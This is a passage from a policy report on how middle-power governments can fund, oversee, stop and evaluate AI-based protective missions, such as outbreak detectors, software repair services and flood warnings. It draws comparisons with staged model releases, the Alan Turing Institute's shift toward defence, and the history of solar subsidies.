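The next step is staged access. A mission can give different users different levels of access to biological data, and it can also release a tool to more users over time. In February 2019 OpenAI released only the smallest version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The model turned out to be fairly harmless, but staging the release was sensible because OpenAI could learn from each stage before starting the next.

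A government using this method should write down in advance what it must observe before it widens access, and what would make it stop. Delay is also harmful, because the flaw finder breaks even only at a deployment share of 30 per cent. The worst outcome would be for criminals to get copies while access widened too slowly for defenders. Starting with hospitals and utilities gives them a head start. If the last stage is a public download, it can't be reversed, and the person who approves it should have to sign for it.

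The fourth safeguard is a named person with the power to stop the work. The mission's director is a poor choice, since directors want to meet their targets. Clinical trials have a better arrangement, in which an independent board sees the results as they arrive and can recommend stopping if patients are being harmed. A mission's safety officer could have the power to suspend spending, computing time and releases for 30 days without anyone's permission. A minister could overrule the officer, but only in writing.

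The power should belong to an office as well as a person, and a rule should specify in advance who takes it over, so that it survives a reorganisation such as the closure of DSIT. The officer also needs protection from dismissal for using the power, and enough technical staff to know when to use it.

### Warning signs and stopping rules

Most failed missions probably harm no one, but they use money and staff that could have protected people in some other way. Each warning sign in the table can have an innocent explanation, so a manager should investigate before acting on it.

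| Warning sign | How to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Vague target | Ask two outsiders, separately, whether a given result would meet it | Nobody can yet set an honest figure |
| No user | Ask for the signed commitment and the budget for running costs | The agency has been reorganised and its successor hasn't signed yet |
| Slipping deadline | Compare the expected finish date with last year's | A single delay, such as late equipment |
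| Relabelled projects | Work out how much money goes to projects planned before the mission | An existing project may be the best place to start |

The rate at which a team's expected finish date slips can be more informative than a single missed deadline. Suppose that in January 2027 a team expects to finish in January 2030, and a year later it expects to finish in July 2030. If the date keeps slipping by six months a year, the remaining two and a half years will take five, and the team will finish in January 2033. If the date slips by a full year every year, the team is getting no closer to finishing.

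Relabelling is harder to detect, because applicants learn which words a funder wants. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared EU and NIH project descriptions with the papers the projects produced. It found that strategic funding clearly changed what the funders supported, but had a more moderate effect on what the researchers published. Part of the difference may reflect how hard it is to change direction, as Myers found, rather than any attempt to mislead. Either way, a manager who reads only the project summaries will overestimate how much has changed. What a team has produced and how its members spend their time are better evidence.

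A selection rule can help prevent the problem. In some Swedish programmes, according to the OECD, the innovation agency Vinnova first ranks proposals on scientific quality and business case. A partnership from outside government then chooses from those that pass, based on how well they fit the programme's plan. A slightly weaker laboratory can therefore win with a more relevant project. The partners may favour their friends, so they should declare their interests.

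Stopping rules are easiest to agree on before the work begins, when nobody's job depends on them. For a detection mission, the rule might end funding after three years unless the test identifies 90 per cent of sample viruses and at least five hospitals have started to use it. For the flaw finder, the rule might narrow access again if criminals are using the tool and fewer than 30 per cent of defenders have deployed it after two years.

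A mission in trouble may still be worth finishing. Suppose the invented detection mission, which would cost £120 million and score 70, has spent £80 million when its chance of success falls from 50 to 15 per cent. Its score drops to 0.15 × 0.7 × 200, or 21. Finishing it would cost another £40 million, whereas a new software repair service would cost £80 million for a score of 21.6. Detection is still the better buy, because the money already spent is gone in either case. This conclusion depends on the £40 million estimate, and a team that wants to continue has every reason to give a low figure, so somebody outside the mission should estimate the remaining cost.

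Stopping too soon is also a danger. Genetics needed two decades of support, but the OECD notes that governments are already asking young missions with long-term goals to demonstrate results. It recommends evaluations that help a team to learn as well as ones that hold it to account. But it also cites research on UKRI that lists ending investments when necessary among the skills a mission team needs. One way to combine long-term support with a willingness to stop is to end individual projects freely, move their money to other approaches to the same target, and rarely end the mission itself.

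### Drift towards military and commercial aims

Even a well-run mission can stop being protective if whoever controls its funding changes priorities. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, is not a mission, but it shows how quickly a government can redirect a research body. Since its founding in 2015, it had worked in areas including health and environmental sustainability.

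In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the Alan Turing Institute to prioritise defence and national security. He added that its "longer-term funding arrangement" could be reviewed, according to The Independent. The institute receives £100 million from the government, and staff warned that it could collapse without this money, according to the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*. Some of them complained to the charity regulator, the Charity Commission. It opened a compliance case, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025).

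The Alan Turing Institute agreed in mid-August to "step up" its work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025). Its chair, Doug Gurr, said that defence should not be the "sole focus" and that some work on health and the environment would continue. Three weeks later the chief executive, Jean Innes, announced that she was resigning. The BBC's *Head of UK's Turing AI Institute resigns after funding threat* quotes her as saying that the institute was completing its transformation programme.

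Kyle left the post in a reshuffle that same month, but the institute was set to continue with its focus on defence, according to Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). In October the institute launched a programme covering defence, national security, health and the environment (Claridge, *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*, 2025). The outcome was therefore milder than the original demand, but judging how much civilian work survived would require the budget and staff numbers for each theme before and after the change.

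There is a serious case for what the government did. A country that can't defend itself may lose its power stations and hospitals to an attack, and better flood warnings wouldn't make up for that loss. Ministers also have a right to set priorities for an institute that depends on public money. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) argues that the institute was partly to blame, since researchers and former staff had long criticised it for having little impact and failing to prepare the government for major advances in AI. The institute also moved from many large projects to fewer initiatives, according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025). That would probably have been a good idea even without the turn to defence.

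The wider argument for defence spending is partly economic. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...* (Bego, 2026), a Chatham House paper on competition in AI, uses "dual-use" for technology with both civilian and military uses. Venture capital for defence start-ups in the United States and Europe reached about $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. All private investment in defence that year exceeded $48 billion. Bego attributes the boom to rising government budgets and the war in Ukraine, where cheap drones and commercial technology such as Starlink have been important.

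Bego argues that this money could help smaller countries catch up in AI, and counts the UK and South Korea among those with growing dual-use industries. Military contracts helped create Silicon Valley, and a drone company's navigation software might later guide rescue crews through smoke. But Bego calls the paper's conclusions speculative, and the evidence on OSRD and the moon programme suggests that such spillovers vary widely. A government that wants rescue software would do better to pay for it directly than to wait for a weapons programme to produce it.

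The harm to civilian work is easy to underestimate because it appears slowly. If Myers's results carry over, health researchers can't simply switch to defence research on a minister's instruction. Some will leave, and a later minister may have to pay several times the usual grant to get them back. Defence companies with new capital will also compete for the engineers that flood agencies need. Military projects are more often secret, which makes it harder for hospitals and foreign partners to use the results. Bego also warns that closer ties between technology companies and armed forces could deepen distrust between countries.

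Some security work is protective by the audit's definition. A project to keep attackers out of the water supply would qualify because of its purpose, whichever ministry paid for it, while a project to help drones find targets would not. When a minister wants to change a mission, the government should therefore check whether it would still aim to reduce a specific harm. If it wouldn't, the government should close the protective mission openly and score the new one against the alternatives, so that the old budget doesn't pass to it without a decision.

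When a mission drifts toward commercial work, usually no minister has ordered the change. A flood-forecasting team may find that insurers will pay for detailed predictions of property damage, while the households at risk pay nothing. Each contract helps cover the team's costs, and after a few years most of its engineers may be working on insurers' contracts. The income is welcome if it keeps the warning service running. To stop commercial work from displacing public warnings, the government could require in the funding agreement that the warnings remain free and get priority for staff and computing time, and that the team publish the share of each spent on warnings every year.

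## Can one country's choices change the global balance?

A middle power can choose and run its missions well and still make no visible difference beyond its borders, because American technology companies spend so much more. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft put more than $210 billion into data centres and other long-lived assets, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). At that rate, they spend the equivalent of the K-Moonshot budget in less than four hours and the maximum funding for the UK's AI for Science Strategy in about two.

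### How small the budgets are

The table converts national budgets to dollars at approximate rates.

| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | 2026, as the companies forecast it |
| US private investment in AI | $286 billion | 2025 |
| EU "gigafactories" (large AI computing centres), public and private money | About $35 billion | Total sought in a July 2026 tender |
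| UK public contracts for AI | $1.6 billion | 2013 to 2024 |
| K-Moonshot | About $350 million | Whole programme |
| UK AI for Science Strategy | About $180 million | Whole strategy |

The figures for US investment and UK contracts come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Estimates of capital spending depend on which companies are counted. Brookings expected more than $700 billion for the four companies plus Oracle, while *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the total for five companies at up to $828 billion. Spending by the largest four has nearly tripled in two years, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

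Adding the rows together could count the same dollar twice. An investor may fund an AI start-up, which pays a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company may then spend that money on a data centre. The capital spending also covers some things unrelated to AI. Private investment understates AI funding in China, where it came to only $12.4 billion in 2025. Stanford HAI estimates that Chinese state funds put another $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Correcting for these problems would not close a gap of a thousand to one.

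Brookings concludes that scattered national projects, even ones costing a few billion dollars, are unlikely to change the strategic balance. That is hard to dispute if it means the balance between countries competing to build the strongest AI. But a protective mission can succeed without changing that balance, because it needs only to reduce one particular harm.

### All AI spending, or spending on one tool?

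Most of the $700 billion pays for general-purpose computing, and none of it hinders flood warnings. A protective mission's budget is better compared with what the world spends on the same kind of tool. Suppose the world spends £50 million a year on portable virus detectors and a middle power adds £25 million a year. If progress is proportional to spending, a detector that would have taken ten years now takes six years and eight months. Adding the same £25 million to a field that already receives £10 billion a year would bring a ten-year goal forward by about nine days.

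The size of the existing market matters in the same way when a government buys a product. Suppose again that a detector gets 20 per cent cheaper each time total production doubles. If manufacturers have made 10,000 detectors and one government buys 10,000 more, the price falls by 20 per cent for every later buyer. If they have already made a million, the same order cuts the price by about 0.3 per cent.

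But progress isn't always proportional to spending. Sandberg notes that the first studies in a new area often teach researchers a lot, while later ones have to be more extensive to find anything new. A small budget can therefore achieve a lot in a new area. Other technologies need heavy investment before their performance improves quickly, and a middle power that funds one of these alone may run out of money before that happens.

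Comparing spending only within a niche can also make a mission look more powerful than it is. Criminals who attack hospital computers can use general AI models, so part of the $700 billion helps them too. A repair service might double the world's spending on fixing medical software and still fall behind the attackers. This problem hardly arises with floods, because there is no attacker to benefit from better AI. A niche may also be empty for a good reason, for example because experts have tried the idea and found it doesn't work.

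### How solar power became cheap

Solar power is the best-studied case of national policies changing what the rest of the world could buy. Econbrowser's *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* describes American research and public purchasing in the 1970s, Japanese electronics companies that found niche markets in the 1980s, and a Japanese subsidy for rooftop panels from 1994. In 2000, Germany passed a law that quadrupled the market.

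The German law created a feed-in tariff, which let owners of solar panels lock in a fixed price for their electricity when they installed the panels. Germany paid close to 50 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity from panels installed before 2009, so owners could count on recovering the high cost of early panels. By 2016, it paid 10 cents for electricity from new panels. The politicians behind the tariff wanted to build a German industry, but the tariff paid the same for electricity from imported panels, as Energy Transition's *How Germany helped bring down the cost of PV* (2016) points out.

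German companies also developed machines that automated production. Chinese manufacturers used Western capital to buy about $30 billion of equipment from Europe, the United States and Japan. At first, these manufacturers mainly exported their panels, with support from local governments. After the 2009 financial crisis, many European governments cut their subsidies, and China's central government created a home market to save the industry, according to IGCC's *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China*. If no other large buyer had replaced Europe, prices might have fallen much more slowly.

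#### What made the panels cheaper

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, studied a fall in the cost of solar panels from about $29 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, after adjusting for inflation. They began with an equation for the cost, which in simplified form is

**cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (watts per panel × share of panels without faults)**

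They then worked out how much each part of the equation had contributed. Between 1980 and 2001, for example, the share of sunlight that panels turned into electricity rose from 8 to 13 per cent. They calculated the resulting saving by multiplying a type of average cost for the period, about $12.30 per watt, by the natural logarithm of 13 ÷ 8. This gives about $6 per watt of the total $25 fall.

Finally, Kavlak and colleagues assigned each change to the activity that seemed mainly responsible for it.

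| Activity | Share of the fall in cost, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|
| Public and private research | 59% |
| Economies of scale, such as larger factories | 22% |
| Learning from routine production | 7% |
| Other causes | 12% |

Scale became much more important after 2001, when a typical factory's yearly output grew from 13 to 1,000 megawatts.

Feed-in tariffs and other policies that create a market don't have their own row because they work through the activities in the table. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that such policies contributed about 60 per cent of the fall. They add the contributions of scale, learning and half of the research, assuming that companies did half the research and did it because governments had created a market. If private research had contributed nothing, the figure would still be about a third. Up to 23 per cent of the fall may have come from developments outside the solar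 industry, such as better silicon processing for computer chips.

The 60 per cent figure covers market-creating policies in every country, so it doesn't show what Germany alone achieved. *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) comes closer by modelling 15 manufacturers that made about 70 per cent of the world's conventional solar panels between 2010 and 2015. In the model, subsidies encourage innovation by increasing sales. A typical efficiency improvement costs a manufacturer about $109 million. If it saves 2 cents per watt, the manufacturer has to sell about 5.4 billion watts of panels to recover the money, and German demand makes that easier.

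Gerarden then ran the model without subsidies. Buyers would have installed 51 per cent less solar capacity over the six years, even if costs had still fallen as they did. German subsidies accounted for about a quarter of that difference. If manufacturers had also innovated less, installations would have been 78 per cent lower. German subsidies induced some of that innovation, and 86 per cent of the extra solar capacity that resulted was outside Germany.

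The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The 78 per cent figure depends on an assumption, which Gerarden calls "somewhat speculative", that subsidies reduced all other production costs by the same proportion as they reduced costs through efficiency. Allowing for innovation raises the estimated benefits of subsidies by 116 to 139 per cent under this assumption, but by about 4 per cent if subsidies affected only efficiency. The data also begin ten years after the German tariff, so they miss the period when Germany probably mattered most.

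*Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) examined China's local solar subsidies, which 43 of the country's 358 city regions had offered by 2020. It compared these cities with others that had followed similar trends but never offered a subsidy, and found that the subsidies raised solar patenting by an average of 64 per cent. It then used a model to check whether the cities had merely taken business from one another. In the model, local subsidies explain about half of the fall in solar prices, and subsidies for innovation gave the best value. Only the model can separate the effect of innovation subsidies from that of production subsidies, because every city that offered the first also offered the second.

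#### The price of the precedent

Germany's effect on the world solar market was expensive. By 2014, it was paying about €10 billion a year for solar electricity, enough to fund K-Moonshot roughly thirty times over. Project Syndicate's *Germany's Sunshine Daydream*, an opinion article critical of the policy, puts the total subsidies at more than $130 billion. Solar power shows that a middle power can help change a world market, but it doesn't show that a few hundred million pounds would be enough to do so.

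Germany also didn't keep most of the industry it had helped to create. A government that wants cheap pathogen detectors everywhere could accept that result, but one that chose the mission to increase its exports would consider it a failure. Rapid growth can narrow the choice of technologies too. ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020) argues that subsidised Chinese production lowered prices but undermined promising alternatives to the standard solar panel. If one government's orders made a mediocre detector very cheap, a better design might never sell.

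### Would protective AI follow the same path?

Protective AI shares some of the conditions that helped solar power, but lacks others.

| Condition | Solar panels | Protective AI |
|---|---|---|
| One product works almost everywhere | Yes | Often for detectors and software repairs; less for flood warnings, which need local data |
| Costs fall as production grows | Yes | Probably for detectors; software is cheap to copy but expensive to install and maintain |
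| The buyer gets a private benefit | Yes, electricity | Sometimes, as with fewer train breakdowns; rarely for outbreak detection |
| Buyers can measure performance easily | Yes, cost per watt | Partly; a laboratory can test a detector, but severe disasters are rare |
| Nobody adapts to defeat it | Yes | Yes for floods; no for cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| There is time for costs to fall | Decades | Perhaps only a few years for some threats |

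The lack of a private benefit is probably the easiest problem to solve, because a government can create demand through purchases or regulations, as Germany did with its tariff. Time is a harder problem. Solar panels improved for decades before they became cheap, and Germany's support alone lasted more than ten years. If a dangerous capability spreads within three years, a detector that takes as long as solar panels did will arrive too late. Free software can spread much faster than panels, but only to organisations that can run it.

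How much one country's mission helps others also depends on trade. Helveston, He and Davidson (2022) estimate in *Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains* that the global market saved American solar installers about $24 billion. If governments restrict exports of detectors or the AI models that run them, much of the mission's benefit will not reach other countries.

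### One funder can start a technology, but one can't stop it

The unilateralist's curse makes restraint harder but, as Sandberg points out, it helps useful technologies, because they need only one willing funder. Suppose 20 governments and foundations could pay for a protective tool, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of recognising its value. The chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

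With 20 potential funders, the tool will probably be produced, but a single middle power makes less difference. The other 19 already have an 86 per cent chance of producing it, so the country's commitment adds only 14 percentage points. If just five funders could pay for it, the other four would have a 34 per cent chance, and a commitment would add 66 points. The single-funder argument is therefore most useful for choosing tools that few others will support. Sandberg suggests a way to spot them: "That something is unglamorous is often a good sign." A better method for transporting virus samples, for example, may be more promising than another AI system for designing drugs.

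One country can pay to develop a new technology, but it can seldom spread it alone. For a detector to be useful abroad, for example, hospitals there have to buy it, train their staff and act on the results.

### What a country achieves by not funding something

A middle power can also leave a risky capability out of its missions, but the direct effect is usually small. Suppose a country provides 2 per cent of the world's effort on a capability that is ten years away. If it withdraws and nobody replaces it, the capability arrives about two and a half months later. If others increase their spending to compensate, there may be no delay.

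The United States made a much larger withdrawal in 1996, when Congress banned federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. This ruled out most work on embryonic stem cells, though a 2001 policy allowed federally funded research on 61 existing cell lines. According to Sandberg, private funders continued their support, American states provided money to keep researchers from moving abroad, and the field carried on worldwide. The ban may have slowed the field, but even the world's largest funder of medical research could not stop it by withholding money.

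Sandberg concludes from a wider set of cases that bans can work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority can decide and enforce. Countries have largely succeeded in banning human reproductive cloning because there is so little demand for it. American controls on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s largely failed because people could easily copy the code. Training the most powerful AI models requires huge data centres, which makes it easier to control. But demand for AI is enormous, several companies and countries are competing, and anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it.

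Declining to fund a risky capability can still do some good by changing where people work. Suppose a government cancels a mission that employs 100 engineers. Sixty join companies doing the same work, 15 move abroad to continue it, and 25 join a detection mission. If 10,000 people worldwide work on the risky capability and only 50 work on the detectors, the first group shrinks by 0.25 per cent and the second grows by 50 per cent.

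The benefit in this example comes almost entirely from where the 25 engineers go. A government should therefore offer the new jobs when it closes the old mission and expect to pay for retraining, since moving researchers to a new subject is rarely cheap. If it saves the money instead, all 100 may continue the risky work for somebody else.

### Will AI companies do it anyway?

Google already gives away weather models, and OpenAI and Anthropic help to repair open-source software. A national mission can duplicate such work, and it can also lead a company to do less of it. Suppose a firm planned to repair 300 flaws a year, but cuts that to 100 when a national service starts repairing 500 others. The total rises from 300 to 600, so the service has added 300 repairs, although it would naturally report 500. The firm's engineers may do something useful with the time they save, but the government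 can't assume they will spend it on protective work.

Public funding can add to private research instead of displacing it. Azoulay and colleagues found that American medical research grants increased private patenting overall. In solar power, public demand gave manufacturers a reason to do more research. But drug and solar companies could sell the results, so public funding seems less likely to attract private money to a tool for a small water company or a rural clinic. Companies are also less likely to build such a tool on their own, however.

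Free tools from companies may not last. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, fears about AI spending helped wipe $1 trillion off leading technology shares in late October 2026. Chang reports that investors are watching for returns. A company under that pressure might end free computing credits or stop updating a model that earns it nothing. A middle power could prepare by keeping a copy of any open model it relies on and staff who can maintain it. It could then take over a useful tool without having paid to duplicate it.

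### Could general progress overwhelm a niche?

Rapid progress in general AI can make a specialised tool obsolete, as ARIA recognised when it dropped its plan to build specialised AI systems. A government can reduce this risk by spending on things that a better model can't replace. Even a model that reads genetic sequences more accurately depends on a sample, a sequencing machine and a laboratory that trusts the result. Cleaner air and offline copies of hospital records will also be useful whichever model is best.

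Progress could also increase the danger faster than a mission reduces it. Suppose a security tool halves a country's yearly losses from cyberattacks, from £100 million to £50 million. If AI triples the number of attacks and the tool still stops half, yearly losses will be £150 million, compared with £300 million without the tool. The tool would then be preventing £150 million in losses a year instead of £50 million, but an observer might conclude that the mission had failed because losses were higher than before it began.

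The result is much worse if the new attacks get around the tool, because losses then rise to £250 million while the benefit stays at £50 million. The objection is therefore strongest against tools that recognise particular kinds of attack, and weaker against those that limit the damage from any attack. It gives a country a reason to support restraint on dangerous AI as well as protection, since £250 million is a heavy loss even with a working tool.

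### Acting alone or pooling

Countries with small budgets can achieve more by combining them. Suppose five countries each have £40 million for outbreak detection, and each needs £15 million of it to build the same software and library of virus sequences. If each builds its own, they have £125 million left between them for laboratories and staff. If they build the shared parts once, they have £185 million left, 48 per cent more.

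Brookings proposes that middle powers develop industrial AI by sharing whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, computing centres, testing and carefully governed datasets, while each keeps control of its own applications. Companies could train a shared model without their raw data leaving the factory. The same arrangement would suit hospitals that want to improve a detection model but can't send patient records abroad. Governments could also open their public purchasing to one another's suppliers.

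Pooling can be difficult. EU member states still compete over who will host computing centres, whose companies will lead and who will pay. Brookings notes that the public money on offer for gigafactories has shrunk since the EU announced them in 2025. Pooling also doesn't remove dependence on outsiders. Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors, is developing models for robots and industry, but it plans to use about 27,500 processors from the American company Nvidia. A group of middle powers could also face American pressure. Reuters reported in August 2026 that a draft State Department letter warned countries against joining initiatives that duplicated an American-led one on AI supply chains. It is unclear whether officials sent the letter.

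Solar power didn't need a joint programme. Countries acted at different times and for their own reasons, and each built on what others had done. But Gerarden sees benefits abroad as a reason to coordinate, because a government that counts only benefits at home will spend too little. If 86 per cent of a mission's benefit goes to other countries, as with the innovation that German subsidies induced, a project worth £100 million to the world is worth only £14 million to the country paying for it. If the project cost £20 million, a government that counted only its own benefit would reject it, although the world would gain a net £80 million.

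A joint programme probably makes most sense for vaccines, where CEPI already exists, and for shared data and standards. When the problem is local, such as a flood agency that can't reach residents, waiting for an agreement would mostly cause delay. One country can also start building a tool alone and invite others to join once it works, provided it uses data formats and licences they can accept.

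### Measuring whether anything changed

A government should choose its measures and record their starting values before a mission begins. Otherwise, the mission's managers can later pick whichever number has improved. Each measure also needs a comparison that shows what would have happened without the mission.

| Measure | What to record | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | Hours from the arrival of a disguised, harmless test sample to its correct identification | Hospitals that join later, in an order drawn by lot |
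| Repair time | Days from confirming a flaw until 90 per cent of affected operators have installed a repair | Similar flaws that a lottery leaves to the usual process |
| Warning lead time | Hours between residents receiving a warning and the water reaching them | The old forecasting and alert procedure, run in parallel without sending alerts |
| Foreign adoption | Number of foreign agencies that use the tool in their regular work | What those agencies used before, and similar agencies that get access later |

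Comparing a mission's hospitals with similar hospitals outside it can greatly change the result. Suppose repair time falls from 60 to 30 days in the mission's hospitals, but also falls from 60 to 40 in the others because everybody's software has improved. The mission has then saved 10 days, not 30. This is a simple version of the method Banares-Sanchez and colleagues used for Chinese cities.

Lotteries make the comparison more reliable, but they aren't always acceptable. A repair service shouldn't use one to decide whether to fix a flaw that could shut down intensive care. It could fix the most dangerous flaws immediately and hold a lottery among the rest only when it doesn't have enough staff to repair them all. Test samples and rehearsals are also useful, because a country can run dozens of them a year without waiting for a real outbreak or flood.

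To tell whether the balance has shifted, a government has to measure attackers as well as defenders. Suppose attackers used to exploit a typical flaw 40 days after its discovery, and defenders took 60 days to repair it, so systems were exposed for 20 days. Three years later, attackers need 10 days and defenders need 30. Repairs are twice as fast, but systems are still exposed for 20 days. If repairs would still have taken 60 days without the mission, exposure would have grown to 50 days, so the mission has kept the balance from getting worse. The government should report both the unchanged exposure and the 30 days of additional exposure that the mission prevented.

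Foreign adoption is the most direct sign of a global effect and the easiest to exaggerate. A thousand downloads may include students, researchers and people who never opened the file. Suppose 40 foreign flood agencies use a country's tool every day, but 30 of them would otherwise have used an equally good free model from Google. The mission has changed only what the other 10 agencies can do. An evaluator should check whether people in those places receive earlier warnings.

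A mission with a large effect abroad is also harder to measure, because the countries in the comparison benefit too. Someone who compared solar installations in Germany with those elsewhere would have treated much of Germany's achievement as part of the background trend. To reduce this problem, evaluators can record forecasts of cost and adoption before the mission starts, or compare the mission's tool with a similar one that no government has supported. They can also have volunteer foreign agencies start using the tool in two groups, six months apart. Until the second group starts, evaluators can see from it what would have happened without the tool.
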